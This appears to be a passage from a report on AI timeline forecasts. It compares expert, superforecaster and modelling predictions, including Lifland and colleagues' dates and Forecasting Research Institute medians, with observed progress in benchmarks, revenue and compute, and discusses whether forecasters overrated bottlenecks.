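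Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They haven't established why the model was wrong. It may have overestimated how much a shortage of experimental compute would slow research, or underestimated how quickly AI was improving at research.

The new dates depend heavily on a METR report, and outsiders can't see its most informative evidence. Several of the methods used to produce the dates also extend recent trends without allowing for slower growth in compute. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they wanted companies to pause or slow down, and they acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors.

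### What expert panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. The institute asked when AI would outperform professionals in the top 10% of their field in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events.

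This is similar to the milestone that Lifland and colleagues think AI might reach before 2028. The difference may partly reflect timing, since the institute polled its panel in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic. The question is also demanding, because AI has to outperform top professionals in every occupation, including the one that is hardest for AI.

The wording of a question can change forecasts even more. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the AI Futures Project cites, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for machines being able to fully automate every occupation, although the two milestones are closely related.

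Economists disagree just as widely about AI's effects on economic growth. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) contrast Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to US output over ten years with arguments that it could raise world economic growth above 30% a year.

### How past forecasts have done

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, but experts underestimated it too. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. The first two forecasts in the table are Todd's own, and most people on the same panel expected even less progress.

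| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
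| Largest AI company's annual revenue (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

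Todd's comparison covers a short period of unusually fast progress, so it doesn't show that forecasters always underestimate progress. Todd also made only a few formal forecasts, and one of them, that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, may turn out too high.

### Did forecasters overrate bottlenecks?

Some forecasts clearly overstated these limits. Davidson expected the world's spending on AI computing power to double about every three years once people recognised AI's potential, but hyperscalers' investment has been doubling about every 16 months. Davidson also assumed, to be deliberately conservative, that algorithms' efficiency would double every 2.5 years, but it doubles in less than eight months at the threefold annual gain that Cunningham and colleagues use. According to the AI Futures Project, updating Davidson's model with recent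 data moves its median date for human-level AI from the early 2040s to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Kokotajlo also expected a bottleneck that has yet to slow progress. In December 2025 he thought that time horizons had been growing unusually fast because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. He expected growth to slow towards its long-run rate once reinforcement learning took up most of their training compute, which he thought would happen soon. But METR's latest trend shows time horizons doubling every 3.6 months.

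But Todd gives a different explanation for the errors on benchmarks. Progress had accelerated in 2024, and many forecasters, including Todd, assumed that it would partly return to its earlier pace. Todd had also misunderstood how benchmark scores rise. An increase from 2% to 4% reflects about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so low scores can hide rapid improvement. Someone could make both mistakes without expecting any particular bottleneck, and panel medians don't show the forecasters' reasoning.

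Several predictions of slowdowns and shortages came true. OpenAI stopped making each pre-training run about 100 times larger than the last, and memory became scarce, as Dean had expected. Forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on total output and employment by late 2026. But capability kept improving quickly, partly because developers found other ways to use their compute. It is too early to judge forecasts that compute growth will slow towards the end of the decade.

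Forecasts of AI's spread have a more mixed record than forecasts of its capability. They were too low for revenue and slightly too low for use of AI at work, but accurate for the wider economy. Revenue can far exceed expectations without much effect on total economic output, because a small group of programmers and firms accounts for much of the spending.

A forecaster who correctly predicted in 2024 how quickly AI would advance in mathematics might also have wrongly expected a visible economic boom by now. So the panels' record on benchmarks is a good reason to expect AI to outperform top professionals before 2047, but a much weaker reason to expect firms to replace those professionals soon afterwards.
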